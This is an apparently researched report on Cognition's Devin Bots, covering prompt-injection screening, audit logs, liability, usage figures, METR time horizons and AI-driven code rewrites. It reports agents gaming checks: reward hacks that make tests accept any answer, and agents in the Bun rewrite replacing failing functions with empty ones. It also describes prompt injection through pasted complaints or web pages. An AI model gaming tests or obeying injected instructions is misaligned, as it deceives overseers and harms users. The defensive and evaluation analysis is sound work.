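Cognition's *AI Guardrails* describes a screening service for enterprise customers that checks users' messages and pull request comments for signs of prompt injection, attempts to extract data, and violations of company policy. An administrator can choose to log a suspicious message, warn the user, block the message or end the session. Devin still processes the message if the service only logs it or warns the user.

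Cognition does not list web pages, tickets or files among the things this service screens, and Datadog points out that a guardrail can only catch what passes through it. Screening might therefore catch the malicious complaint if someone pastes it into a chat with Devin, but miss it if the agent later opens it on a web page. A filter can also miss an attack that does pass through it. GitLab, which has similar protections in its own AI product, warns that no system can guarantee complete protection.

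Devin can also be set to respond to pull request comments from all other bots, none of them, or only those on a list. The list is the safer choice for a public repository where many automated tools can comment.

The shop should assume that some attack will eventually work and limit what a deceived agent can do. One Bot could read public complaints, with no access to the code or the customer database, and pass a short description of each fault to a second Bot that can change the code. A malicious instruction might still end up in the description, but the first Bot would have nothing valuable to leak, and the second Bot's changes would still go through tests and review.

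### What an audit log has to show

An *audit log* records who or what took which action, when, and with whose permission. This is fairly simple when an engineer changes a file. But when a person instructs a Bot, the Bot instructs several agents, and perhaps only one of them changes any code. A useful log has to link the person, the Bot, the agents and the code change.

Suppose Ana, who works in customer support, asks the shop's Bot to fix the original shipping bug. The Bot starts two agents, one to repair the code and one to test the checkout, and an engineer named Ben merges the repair. The table shows what the log might contain, without the times.

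| Entry | Who or what acted | Action and tool | Model | Permission | Approver | Caused by entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Asks for the repair in Slack | – | May use this Bot | – | – |
| 2 | Bot | Starts Agent A to fix the code | X | May start sessions | None needed | 1 |
| 3 | Bot | Starts Agent B to test the checkout | X | May start sessions | None needed | 1 |
| 4 | Agent A | Changes one character in the code editor | Y | May write to the shop's repository | None needed | 2 |
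| 5 | Agent B | Places a $50 order in the browser | Z | May use the test shop | None needed | 3 |
| 6 | Agent A | Opens a pull request through Git | Y | May write to the shop's repository | None needed | 4 |
| 7 | Ben | Merges the pull request on GitHub | – | May merge | Ben | 6 |

If the repair proves harmful, the shop can work back from Ben's merge through Agent A and the Bot to Ana's request. Without the last column, it would see only that two agents started at about the same time, and would have to guess which instruction led to the change. If model Y turns out to make this mistake often, the team can use the model name to look for its other changes. The permission shows whether an agent had more access than the job required.

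The log should also link to the exact instructions and what the agent read before it acted. If Ana pasted in a complaint containing a hidden instruction, the table alone would list her as the source of a change she never wanted.

Agents must not be able to edit the log, because a deceived or faulty agent could remove the evidence. Amazon records its DevOps agent's activity in a journal that can't be altered, according to AWS's *Security for Amazon DevOps Agent activated from Amazon Web Services Support*.

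### What Devin's audit logs document

Cognition advertises "comprehensive audit logs" on its product page, but *Get Audit Logs*, its technical reference for an older way of retrieving them, defines only one field for an entry, an ID. Entries can contain other fields, and presumably do, but the reference doesn't specify whether they name the Bot, the agent or the model. Only enterprise administrators can retrieve logs this way. According to Cognition, a newer interface offers logs for a whole enterprise or for one organization within it.

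Some of the information in Ana's example is available in other places:

- When screening catches a suspicious message, the record includes the message, the rule it matched, the action taken and a link to the session.
- A Bot can have its own Slack account, according to Cognition, which separates its messages from those of other Devin sessions.
- Slack channels dedicated to one Devin session can show a live log of the tools it uses.
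- Users can see whether a security profile covers their session and which addresses it may contact.
- GitHub records who merged each change.

A customer would still have to combine these records. This documentation does not describe an entry that connects Ana's request to the Bot, the Bot to Agent A, and Agent A to the merged change. It also does not guarantee a record of which model made the change, which matters because a Bot can switch models during a job. The approval may be recorded only in GitHub, and if Devin opened the pull request under a user's name, GitHub may show that person as its author.

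The record of a long project is harder to follow because users can't continue a Devin session after 30 days. The history of a two-month project is spread over several sessions, even if the Bot stays the same.

Replit, which makes another AI coding tool, documents this more fully in *Audit Logs*. It logs agent activity and publishes a catalog of the logged events and the information each one contains. A prospective Bot customer could ask Cognition for a similar catalog. The customer could also give a Bot a harmless job that needs two agents, export the log, and try to fill in the table above from it.

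### Who answers for a harmful change

A Bot can't pay compensation or lose its job, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies. Suppose Agent A's repair accidentally gives every customer free shipping for a weekend. Ana asked for the change, Ben merged it, an administrator gave the Bot access to the checkout, and Cognition supplied the product. The shop would have to deal with its customers and pay for the postage. Whether it could recover any of that cost from Cognition would depend on their contract and the law that applies.

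Cognition warns that Devin can introduce bugs or suggest insecure code, and advises customers to review its code and require checks before merging. This leaves customers with much of the practical work of preventing harm, but doesn't settle who is legally liable.

Within the shop, it is reasonable to blame Ben, the last person to approve the change, if he had time to read it, but not if the shop expected him to approve hundreds of changes a day. When a change merges automatically, nobody approves it individually, so the person who set the rule for automatic merging should answer for it. Each Bot also needs a named owner who reviews its access, reads its alerts and can stop it. When the owner leaves the company, someone else has to take over.

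### What banks and public bodies require

US banking regulators told banks in joint guidance in June 2023 that using an outside company does not reduce their duty to operate safely and follow the law. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also keeps banks fully responsible when they use outside technology companies. It requires their contracts with these companies to cover matters such as data protection and, for important services, the right to inspect the supplier. A bank that uses Devin, as Citigroup does, therefore needs records it can show to its auditors and regulators.

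Banks also commonly require that changes be approved by someone other than the person who made them. A Bot can weaken this rule. If Ben tells a Bot exactly what to change and then approves its pull request, the record shows the Bot as the author and Ben as the reviewer, but only one person was involved. The bank could prevent this by barring anyone who instructed the Bot on a change from approving it. Enforcing that automatically would require a reliable record of who instructed the Bot.

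On its individual and small-team plans, Cognition may train models on customers' data by default, although paying customers can opt out. It says it never trains on an enterprise customer's data without prior written consent.

Cognition has had a SOC 2 Type II report since September 2024, which means that an independent auditor checked whether its security controls worked over a period of time. Its product page also carries a badge for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both concern how Cognition protects its systems and data, so neither would reveal that the shop had given its Bot access to the wrong repository. According to the Cognition Trust Center, customers must request access and sign a confidentiality agreement before they can read the detailed documents.

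US federal agencies generally need a cloud service to be authorized under *FedRAMP*, the government's program for assessing the security of such services. Cognition's product page displays a FedRAMP badge, but the page predates the launch of Bots, and the badge doesn't show which products the authorization covers. Around the same time, Cognition described its federal security documentation as covering Devin Desktop, which runs partly on the user's own machine. An agency that wants to use Bots would have to confirm that the authorization includes them and the cloud computers on which their agents work.

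## What Cognition's usage figures measure

Cognition supports its case for Bots with several growth figures. It reports that beta testers merged 4.5 times as many pull requests per message, and that one engineer went from 50 pull requests a week to 1,900. It told Shao that use of Bots grew tenfold in two weeks. At Merge Tokyo, its annual event in Japan, the company said its own merged pull requests had increased 40-fold in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *「チームの限界を決めるのは、技術ではなく目標の大きさ」Cognition社内とみずほ証券、DeNAら日本企業のDevin活用* (2026). On December 3, Cognition added that daily merges of Devin pull requests had risen 95% since September.

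| Figure | Who it covers | Period | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times as many merged pull requests per message | Beta testers of Bots | Not given | Number of testers, starting level, what they used before |
| Bot use up tenfold | Dozens of early-access customers | Two weeks | Starting level, what counts as use |
| From 50 to 1,900 pull requests a week | One engineer | Not given | Size of the changes, how many were useful |
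| Merged pull requests up 40-fold | Cognition itself | One year | Starting level, growth in staff |
| Merged pull requests per day up 95% | Devin as a whole | Almost three months | Starting level, number of customers |

Only the engineer's figure includes counts, and it covers one person. None of the five figures shows whether anyone finished a product sooner or made a better one.

### Merged pull requests per message

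Suppose a programmer at the online shop sends Devin 100 messages in October and merges 20 changes. In November the programmer switches to a Bot, sends 20 messages and merges 18 changes.

| | Messages | Merged changes | Merged changes per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, without a Bot | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| November, with a Bot | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |

The ratio rises 4.5 times, the same as Cognition's figure, but the shop gets two fewer changes. Total output is the ratio multiplied by the number of messages, so when the ratio rises 4.5 times, output grows only if people send more than about 22% (1/4.5) as many messages as before. If the programmer had sent 50 messages in November at the same ratio, the shop would have received 45 changes, more than twice as many as in October. Cognition's figure is consistent with either a rise or a fall in output.

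The ratio does measure how much work follows from each instruction. In October the programmer wrote five messages for every merged change, perhaps an assignment, two corrections, a reminder and an answer to a question. In November the programmer wrote about one. Cognition designed Bots to reduce this work, which helps someone who would rather do something else. If each message takes three minutes, the programmer saved four hours in a month and merged two fewer changes, which many people would consider a good trade.

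Bots also score higher on this ratio for reasons that may not help anyone. A Bot can start work on a schedule or after an alert, so it can add pull requests without a message. A two-page brief counts as one message, the same as "yes, go ahead". The ratio also leaves out the time people spend reading the resulting code, which may be more than the time they save on messages.

### Growth in use

Tenfold growth in two weeks means use doubled about every four days, which is easy from a low starting point. If one engineer at each early-access customer tries a Bot and nine colleagues join over the next two weeks, use rises tenfold without anyone using Bots more than before. The figure does suggest that people who got access kept using Bots, or at least that newcomers more than replaced those who stopped.

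Cognition charted steep growth in computing use (ACUs) for Devin as a whole over the year to August 2026. ACUs measure computing rather than results, so an agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds more to the total than one that fixes the bug in an hour.

The engineer went from 50 to 1,900 pull requests a week, a 38-fold increase. Fifty a week is already ten per working day, so the engineer probably relied heavily on agents before the increase. Nobody could review 1,900 a week alone, so other people or automated checks must have handled most of them, if they were reviewed at all. An engineer could produce that many in a week by updating the same library in 1,900 small programs. That work might be well worth doing, but it is very different from building 1,900 features.

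Cognition's own 40-fold increase equals growth of about 36% a month. The company announced the figure on November 24, a week after Bots went on sale, so most of the growth probably came from Devin in general, although Cognition may have used Bots internally before the launch. Cognition's business also grew that year. If its engineering staff tripled, for example, merged pull requests per engineer would have risen about 13-fold. That would still be a large increase in output per engineer, unless the average pull request became much smaller.

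There is some indirect evidence on that last point. Merged Devin pull requests rose 95% between September and December, while Cognition's revenue run-rate rose about 56%, so the company earned roughly a fifth less per merged pull request. Cheaper sessions or smaller changes could explain this. The mix of work is also shifting. Cognition reports that about 20% of Devin sessions now involve security, and that security scans increased fivefold in two months. A scan that finds the same outdated library in 100 repositories can lead to 100 almost identical pull requests.

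### SuperJenny and Monster Walk

The most detailed account of a Bot team at work comes from a user called SuperJenny, who reports having about 20 AI teammates on the game Monster Walk, with four human check-ins a day. At each check-in, a person reviews what the teammates have done since the last one and decides what comes next.

If each check-in took half an hour, a person would spend two hours a day on the whole team, or six minutes per teammate. That is enough to answer a question or look at a short recording, but not to read each teammate's code for the day. The arrangement therefore depends on the teammates testing and reviewing each other's work, or on someone accepting that some faults will reach players. A game studio can reasonably accept more faults than a bank, where an error such as a duplicate payment costs people money.

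SuperJenny's account is evidence that one person can organize about 20 AI teammates around a single product and find the arrangement worth describing. Few people would have predicted that from the Answer.AI trial, where Devin finished 3 of 20 tasks. The account doesn't show how often other people succeed with the same setup, because those who gave up after a week have less reason to write about it. It also doesn't show that 20 teammates got more done than five would have. Monster Walk's release history would help answer that. If updates came out more often after the team started, without more crashes or worse ratings from players, the case for a real gain would be much stronger.

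### What large customers report about Devin

Large companies have used Devin for much longer than Bots, and their results are for Devin alone. Decagon had early access to Bots, but Cognition's December announcement mentions the company for using Devin to build the software that runs its AI models.

Citigroup is the most important example. It began using Devin in July 2025 and had expanded its use to about 14,000 engineers by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026). On an October 13 earnings call, the bank's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said that Devin had made in-house development more efficient. She said Citi had brought work back from outside suppliers and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year "as a consequence". The 30% figure is stronger evidence than a count of pull requests because it comes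 from the customer, measures money and has a clear baseline.

It still doesn't measure Citi's overall savings, because a bank that brings work in-house has to pay its own engineers to do it. Suppose vendor bills fall from $100 million to $70 million, while the bank spends $20 million more on its own staff and $2 million on Devin. The bank saves $8 million, not $30 million. A bank can also cut vendor spending for reasons unrelated to AI, such as renegotiating contracts or canceling projects.

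Cognition describes the 30% cut as a return on investment of more than 20 times, above the 6 to 15 times that Wu gave for customers in general, with an average of about 12. EconoTimes notes that nobody has audited those figures. Wu also projected that Citi could save about $1.5 billion in 2026, but this is the supplier's projection, not a result the bank has reported. If that saving is the same as the 30% cut, Citi was spending about $5 billion a year on the vendors affected. At a 20-fold return, Devin would cost the bank $75 million a year, or about $5,400 per engineer. Those amounts are believable for a bank of Citi's size, but they don't show how much of the saving Devin caused.

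EconoTimes also reports that Citi launched products built with Devin 30% to 40% faster than earlier products. The comparison would be more convincing if the projects were similar in size, because teams often try a new tool on projects that suit it.

Results from other customers vary a lot in quality:

- Mercedes-Benz appears as a customer in both of Cognition's recent funding announcements, but neither gives a result for it.
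- Gap, the clothing retailer, recovered millions of dollars in sales that it would have lost to downtime, according to Cognition. Someone had to estimate how long each outage would have lasted without Devin.
- An engineer at Mercor called a productivity gain of 10 to 15 times "a lower bound". That is one person's impression, with no count behind it.
- AngelList dropped Sky, its own system, in favor of Devin Oncall, as Rachleff and colleagues report. Giving up a tool the company had built itself is better evidence than praise, even if Sky was a weak baseline.

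Oncall as a whole now handles thousands of alerts a day, which shows that large companies trust it with live systems. But "handles" could mean anything from sorting an alert to repairing the fault.

Cognition's sales of enterprise licenses in Japan have grown about ninefold in a year, and the company expects to have more than 50 enterprise customers there by the end of 2026, according to DeveloperZine. At Merge Tokyo, Cognition's own event, speakers from Mizuho Securities, the games and internet company DeNA, the business software maker Works Applications and the Norinchukin Bank group described how they had fitted Devin into their organizations and what their employees now do instead. The willingness of serious organizations to discuss Devin in public is some evidence in its favor, but customers that had canceled were unlikely to speak at the event.

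A more specific figure comes from the Japanese city of Sapporo, whose government had to update more than a million lines of old code. The job was estimated at 200 engineer-months, and with Devin it took about a quarter of that, according to 中财网's *“Devin-kun”爆火日本 AI填补工程师巨大缺口* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The size of the saving depends on the estimate, because nobody did the job without Devin. If it would really have taken 120 engineer-months, finishing it in 50 would be a saving of 58% instead of 75%. That is still a large gain, though the agents had the old program as a reference.

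### The McKinsey alliance

On November 16, the day before Bots launched, Cognition and the consulting firm McKinsey announced that they would jointly sell AI software engineering to large companies in the United States and Europe. Cognition will supply Devin. McKinsey will help clients choose projects, set a baseline for cost, speed and quality, and redesign teams around AI (Dina, 2026, *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*).

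The stated reason is that Devin is hard to spread through a large organization. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey, said that coding tools were useful only for narrow tasks until late 2025 and that newer models can work alone for longer. But Hämäläinen said that extending this to 2,000 or 20,000 developers is "a completely different thing".

A small team can adopt a Bot by adding it to a chat channel, but a company with 20,000 developers may have hundreds of teams, each with its own repositories, test systems and rules for approving changes. An agent can't easily check its work on old programs that have few automated tests. Managers also have to decide what people should do with the time they save. If agents write code twice as fast but a release committee still meets once a month, customers may not get anything sooner.

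The two firms point to answers that McKinsey collected between April and June 2026 from 334 people who lead product or engineering work. AI more than doubled productivity in the top quarter of organizations, but 30% of all the organizations became less productive. The survey covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how Devin's customers did, and leaders may be poor judges of productivity in their own departments. McKinsey also benefits from a result that suggests companies need help. Still, companies that sell AI have little reason to exaggerate how often its use goes wrong, so the 30% figure deserves attention. It also shows why a new customer can't predict its own results from a few other customers' successes.

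Setting a baseline before the work begins would fill the biggest gap in Cognition's published figures. Clients should have someone other than McKinsey or Cognition take the final measurements, since both firms want the project to succeed. Comarch, a European software company and Cognition customer, has already set a target of 18 months to rebuild a 20-year-old business system using Devin, which outsiders will be able to check.

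### A trial that would show a real gain

A company with several software teams could find out in a few months whether Bots help. It would write down 50 goals of similar scope, such as adding gift cards to the Android app, and define what counts as finished for each. It would then randomly assign 25 goals to a Bot and 25 to engineers directing ordinary Devin agents. The engineers need Devin too, because otherwise the trial would measure the benefit of coding agents in general. Assigning the goals randomly after they are written prevents anyone from saving the easy ones for the Bot.

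The company would compare the groups on results that matter to it:

| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Goals finished and still in use 60 days later | Work that people abandoned or replaced |
| Hours people spent on instructions, answers, review and repairs | Whether the Bot saved work or only moved it |
| Total cost, including failed attempts | Whether the saving was worth the price |
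| Faults and reversed changes after release | Speed gained by lowering quality |
| Quality, as judged by engineers who don't know which group did the work | Code that works now but will be hard to change |

Quality needs its own measure because, as Cognition itself says, software engineering by agents "remains far from solved". In Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, experienced maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The company could have engineers from outside the trial write similar criteria for each goal before work starts.

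The number of goals needed depends on the size of the gain. A common approximation for each group is

*n* = 16 (*σ*/*δ*)²

where *δ* is the difference the trial should be able to detect and *σ* is how much results normally vary, both measured on a logarithmic scale. This gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose *σ* is 0.8, which means that about two-thirds of the goals take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the typical number of hours. If Bots cut people's hours in half, 22 goals in each group would be enough, so the trial of 50 should detect it. A saving of a quarter would take about 124 in each group, more than most single companies could arrange, but Cognition could pool the goals of several early-access customers.

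## How well AI agents handle long software projects

A Bot can run for weeks, but its running time doesn't measure how hard a job it can finish. Suppose the online shop's Bot places a test order every morning for three weeks. Each order would take a person about five minutes, so the Bot has done 21 five-minute tasks, or less than two hours of work. The shop's Android app would take one person 26 hours, and many of its parts depend on earlier ones, so it is a much longer task even if a team of agents finishes it in a day.

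METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the second kind of length. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a job that takes a person eight hours may take an agent two.

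METR also wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another problem.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long.

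An AI model then attempts each task six times, using a harness that gives it tools. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *H* is the time horizon (the task length at which *P* is 50%), and *b* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer.

The people METR hires don't know the project in advance, so an eight-hour task is a day's work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has maintained the code for years might finish it in a morning. The tasks also come with clear instructions, and a program can check most of the answers. The shop's goal of keeping its checkout "free of pricing errors" is much vaguer.

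### The November 2026 results

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

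The Android project is almost exactly this long. If its instructions were as clear as METR's, one of the best models would have about an even chance of finishing it alone. If the trend continued, in about eight months the best models would have the same even chance of finishing a three-week project for one person, which is about 120 hours of work.

The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that noise in the human times might be inflating the best models' horizons, and that correcting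 it could lower them by about 30%. If the same corrections applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could become anywhere from 19 to 40 hours.

A doubling also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, which makes the recent growth harder to dismiss.

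Models are weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is somewhat like deciding which feature a shop should build next, the kind of decision a Bot faces under the Software Factory template.

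### Success rates in everyday work

Results from inside AI companies are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Work for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
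|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents roughly doubled their success rate in seven months, but they still failed more than half of these tasks. The type of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A Bot may likewise be much better at monitoring the shop's checkout than at rebuilding it, and splitting the rebuild into shorter tasks might help less than METR's curve suggests.

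*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do at work. By Naam's figures, the 80% horizon inside OpenAI, meaning the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, was about 12 minutes. Estimates for the same models based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long.

That comparison has weaknesses. The benchmark figures are projections from a general index of AI ability, not METR's own measurements. Some of the jobs that employees give agents may also be impossible, as Naam acknowledges. And in OpenAI's data, a task counts as a failure if the agent needed any help, even one short answer. A Bot can ask for that answer, so its customers may still get useful work from such tasks. Still, a customer's projects probably resemble OpenAI's daily work more than METR's tidy tasks.

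The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### What a 50% success rate means for a team

Few teams would accept a tool that fails every other time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's estimates for strong earlier models at 16 hours or more for 50% success and 3 to 4 hours for 80%. Those figures give a *b* of about 0.9 in the formula above. If the curve for a model with a 27-hour horizon has the same shape, its success rates would be roughly:

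| Work for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 3 hours | 88% |
| 6 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |

The top row is the least certain because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But the table shows why Cognition advises customers to give Devin jobs of about three hours, even though the best models can sometimes finish jobs that take a person several days.

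Retrying helps with only some failures. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent keeps failing at the shop's sign-in screen, the Bot may have to change the assignment or the model, or ask a person.

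Some apparent successes are also false. In a *reward hack*, an agent passes the check without doing the intended work, for example by making a test accept any answer. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If an agent seemed to finish half of its long tasks, the real share would be 42% or less. A Bot's customer needs a similar way to catch reward hacks.

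### Chains of dependent tasks

A Bot's project is a chain of tasks, so small failure rates compound. If a project needs all ten of its tasks to succeed, and each has a 95% chance of success, the project's chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Now suppose tests and reviews catch four failures in five, and the agents repair all of those. Then 1% of the tasks still fail, and the chance that all ten work rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. The table also shows results for other success rates and for a project of 50 tasks.

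| Success per task | 10 tasks, no checks | 10 tasks, with checks | 50 tasks, no checks | 50 tasks, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% | Almost 0% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 90% | 8% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% | 60% | 90% |

Checks that catch 80% of failures help as much as using an agent that fails a fifth as often. They also make it useful to divide a project into smaller tasks. If a 27-hour task is split into nine three-hour tasks, each with an 88% chance of success, the chance that all nine succeed is only 32%. The same checks raise it to about 80%. Most of the benefit comes from finding a mistake before the next agent builds on it.

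This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely. In practice, they often have a common cause. Suppose a Bot misunderstands the goal in one project out of 20, which ruins all ten tasks, and makes no other mistakes. Each task still succeeds 95% of the time on average, but the whole project also succeeds 95% of the time, instead of 60%. If the checks are based on the same misunderstanding, they may not help the other 5% of projects. A Bot's written plan is therefore worth checking carefully before any agent starts.

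### FrontierCode 2.0

Teams need more from a change than passing tests, so Cognition's FrontierCode also assesses whether a project's maintainers would merge it. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the original tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the previous version of the benchmark, in which an agent gets a copy of a repository and one problem to solve without help. The benchmark then runs tests the agent hasn't seen and grades the change against the maintainer's criteria. These cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions. An agent that fixes the $50 shipping bug but also rewrites the whole checkout could pass every test and still lose points for the unrequested work.

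Cognition said that the original FrontierCode benchmark accepted 81% fewer bad solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test related to the one Cognition used to evaluate the first Devin. If SWE-Bench Pro wrongly passed 10 solutions in 100, FrontierCode would wrongly pass about two.

FrontierCode 2.0, released on October 27, 2026, has 132 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero and no change can score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of the model's changes must have met all the essential criteria. The model lost points for changes that failed an essential criterion and for smaller faults in changes that passed.

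With only 132 tasks, a score near 50% could easily be eight points higher or lower on another set of similar tasks, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

FrontierCode is more relevant to the individual Devin agents than to the Bot that manages them. It scores work on separate problems, which doesn't show whether an agent can make 50 changes to the same program or whether a manager can divide a large project sensibly.

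### Two large rewrites

Two projects from 2026 show how much a person can get done with many agents. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which employs him and bought Bun in December 2025.

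GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild in Rust the software that runs its Copilot agent. One engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team, as Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026).

| | Bun | Copilot agent software |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days to merge | About three and a half months |
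| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

The engineers who led the work made the estimates in the last row, and nobody tested them. Even if the work would have taken only half as long by hand as they estimated, the saving would be very large.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the code, and this discussion became a written guide. After a trial on three files, the agents moved on to all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote or repaired the code, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another applied their corrections.

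The agents' first complete version didn't work at all. Fixing the dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests, and two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions. Early on, some agents ran Git commands that interfered with other agents' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours. A Bot would have to notice and correct such problems itself, so the project is better evidence of what agents can do under an expert human manager than under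 an AI one.

By METR's definition, these three engineer-years of work also don't count as a single task, because translating 1,448 files is mostly a large number of shorter tasks that can run in parallel. Untangling the dependencies between parts of the program was closer to a long task.

### Why rewrites are easier to check

Agents could answer almost every question about what the new code should do by reading the existing Zig version of Bun or running its tests. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on either version, and on Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted.

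GitHub's engineers also had a working product to copy, so they could compare the two versions' behavior.

A new product has neither of these. If the shop wants a loyalty program, someone has to decide whether points expire and what happens to them after a refund. If the agent guesses wrong, its own tests will repeat the mistake. Progress is also harder to measure. Sumner could count the failing tests, but a Bot may build 60% of a loyalty program before finding out that customers don't understand it. The Android project falls in between, because the iPhone app shows most of how the Android app should behave but not how it should look and feel.

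Even Bun's tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which the rewrite broke something that had worked before. In one case, an agent used a temporary number for the size of a block of memory and left a comment about replacing it later. Nobody replaced it, and a reviewer would have had to spot it among a million new lines. As a result, the new version could store about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

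Nineteen regressions is still few for a change of this size, and the new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one. According to Sumner, Claude Code has used the new version since June 17, which gave it a large trial in everyday use. Willison (2026), an outside developer, inspected a copy of Claude Code in July and found a Bun version number higher than any official release, which supports Sumner's account.

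### Code that agents change again and again

A rewrite ends when the new version works, but a Bot may change the same program for months. Each change can pass its tests and still make the next one harder. For example, one agent might write the free-shipping rule into the shop's cart, and others might copy it into the checkout and the confirmation email. When the shop raises the threshold to $60, the next agent may update the cart and checkout but miss the email, which could then show customers a different price from the one they paid.

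*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski et al., 2026) tested agents on 20 programming problems whose requirements grew in stages. At each stage, the agents had to extend their own earlier code without knowing what would be required later, as is usual in real projects. The study measured how much of the code was redundant and how much of its complexity was concentrated in a few overgrown functions.

The agents' code became more redundant in about 90% of the runs, and its complexity became more concentrated in 80%. None of the 11 models solved every stage of any problem. Human-written code in open-source projects was less redundant and stayed about as tidy over time. Asking the agents for cleaner code improved its initial quality, but the quality still declined with each stage.

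The benchmark came out early in 2026, so today's best models would probably solve more stages. It is less clear whether they would keep their code tidier, since training that rewards an agent for passing tests does little to encourage code that is easy to change later. The agents in the study also had no separate reviewer and no time set aside for cleaning up.

A Bot's owner can provide both. Sumner's agents, for example, removed duplicated code in separate rounds once the tests passed. The shop could have its Bot remove duplicated code every month and measure whether similar changes are taking more time or money. Even slight damage from each change can add up. If every change made the next one 1% more expensive, the hundredth would cost about 2.7 times as much as the first.

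### Tests of Devin Bots

METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI did not test Devin Bots in this work. The known results for Bots, including the growth in merged pull requests per message, come from Cognition and its early users. By December 5, 2026, Bots had been on sale for 18 days, so a three-week independent test started at launch would not yet be finished.

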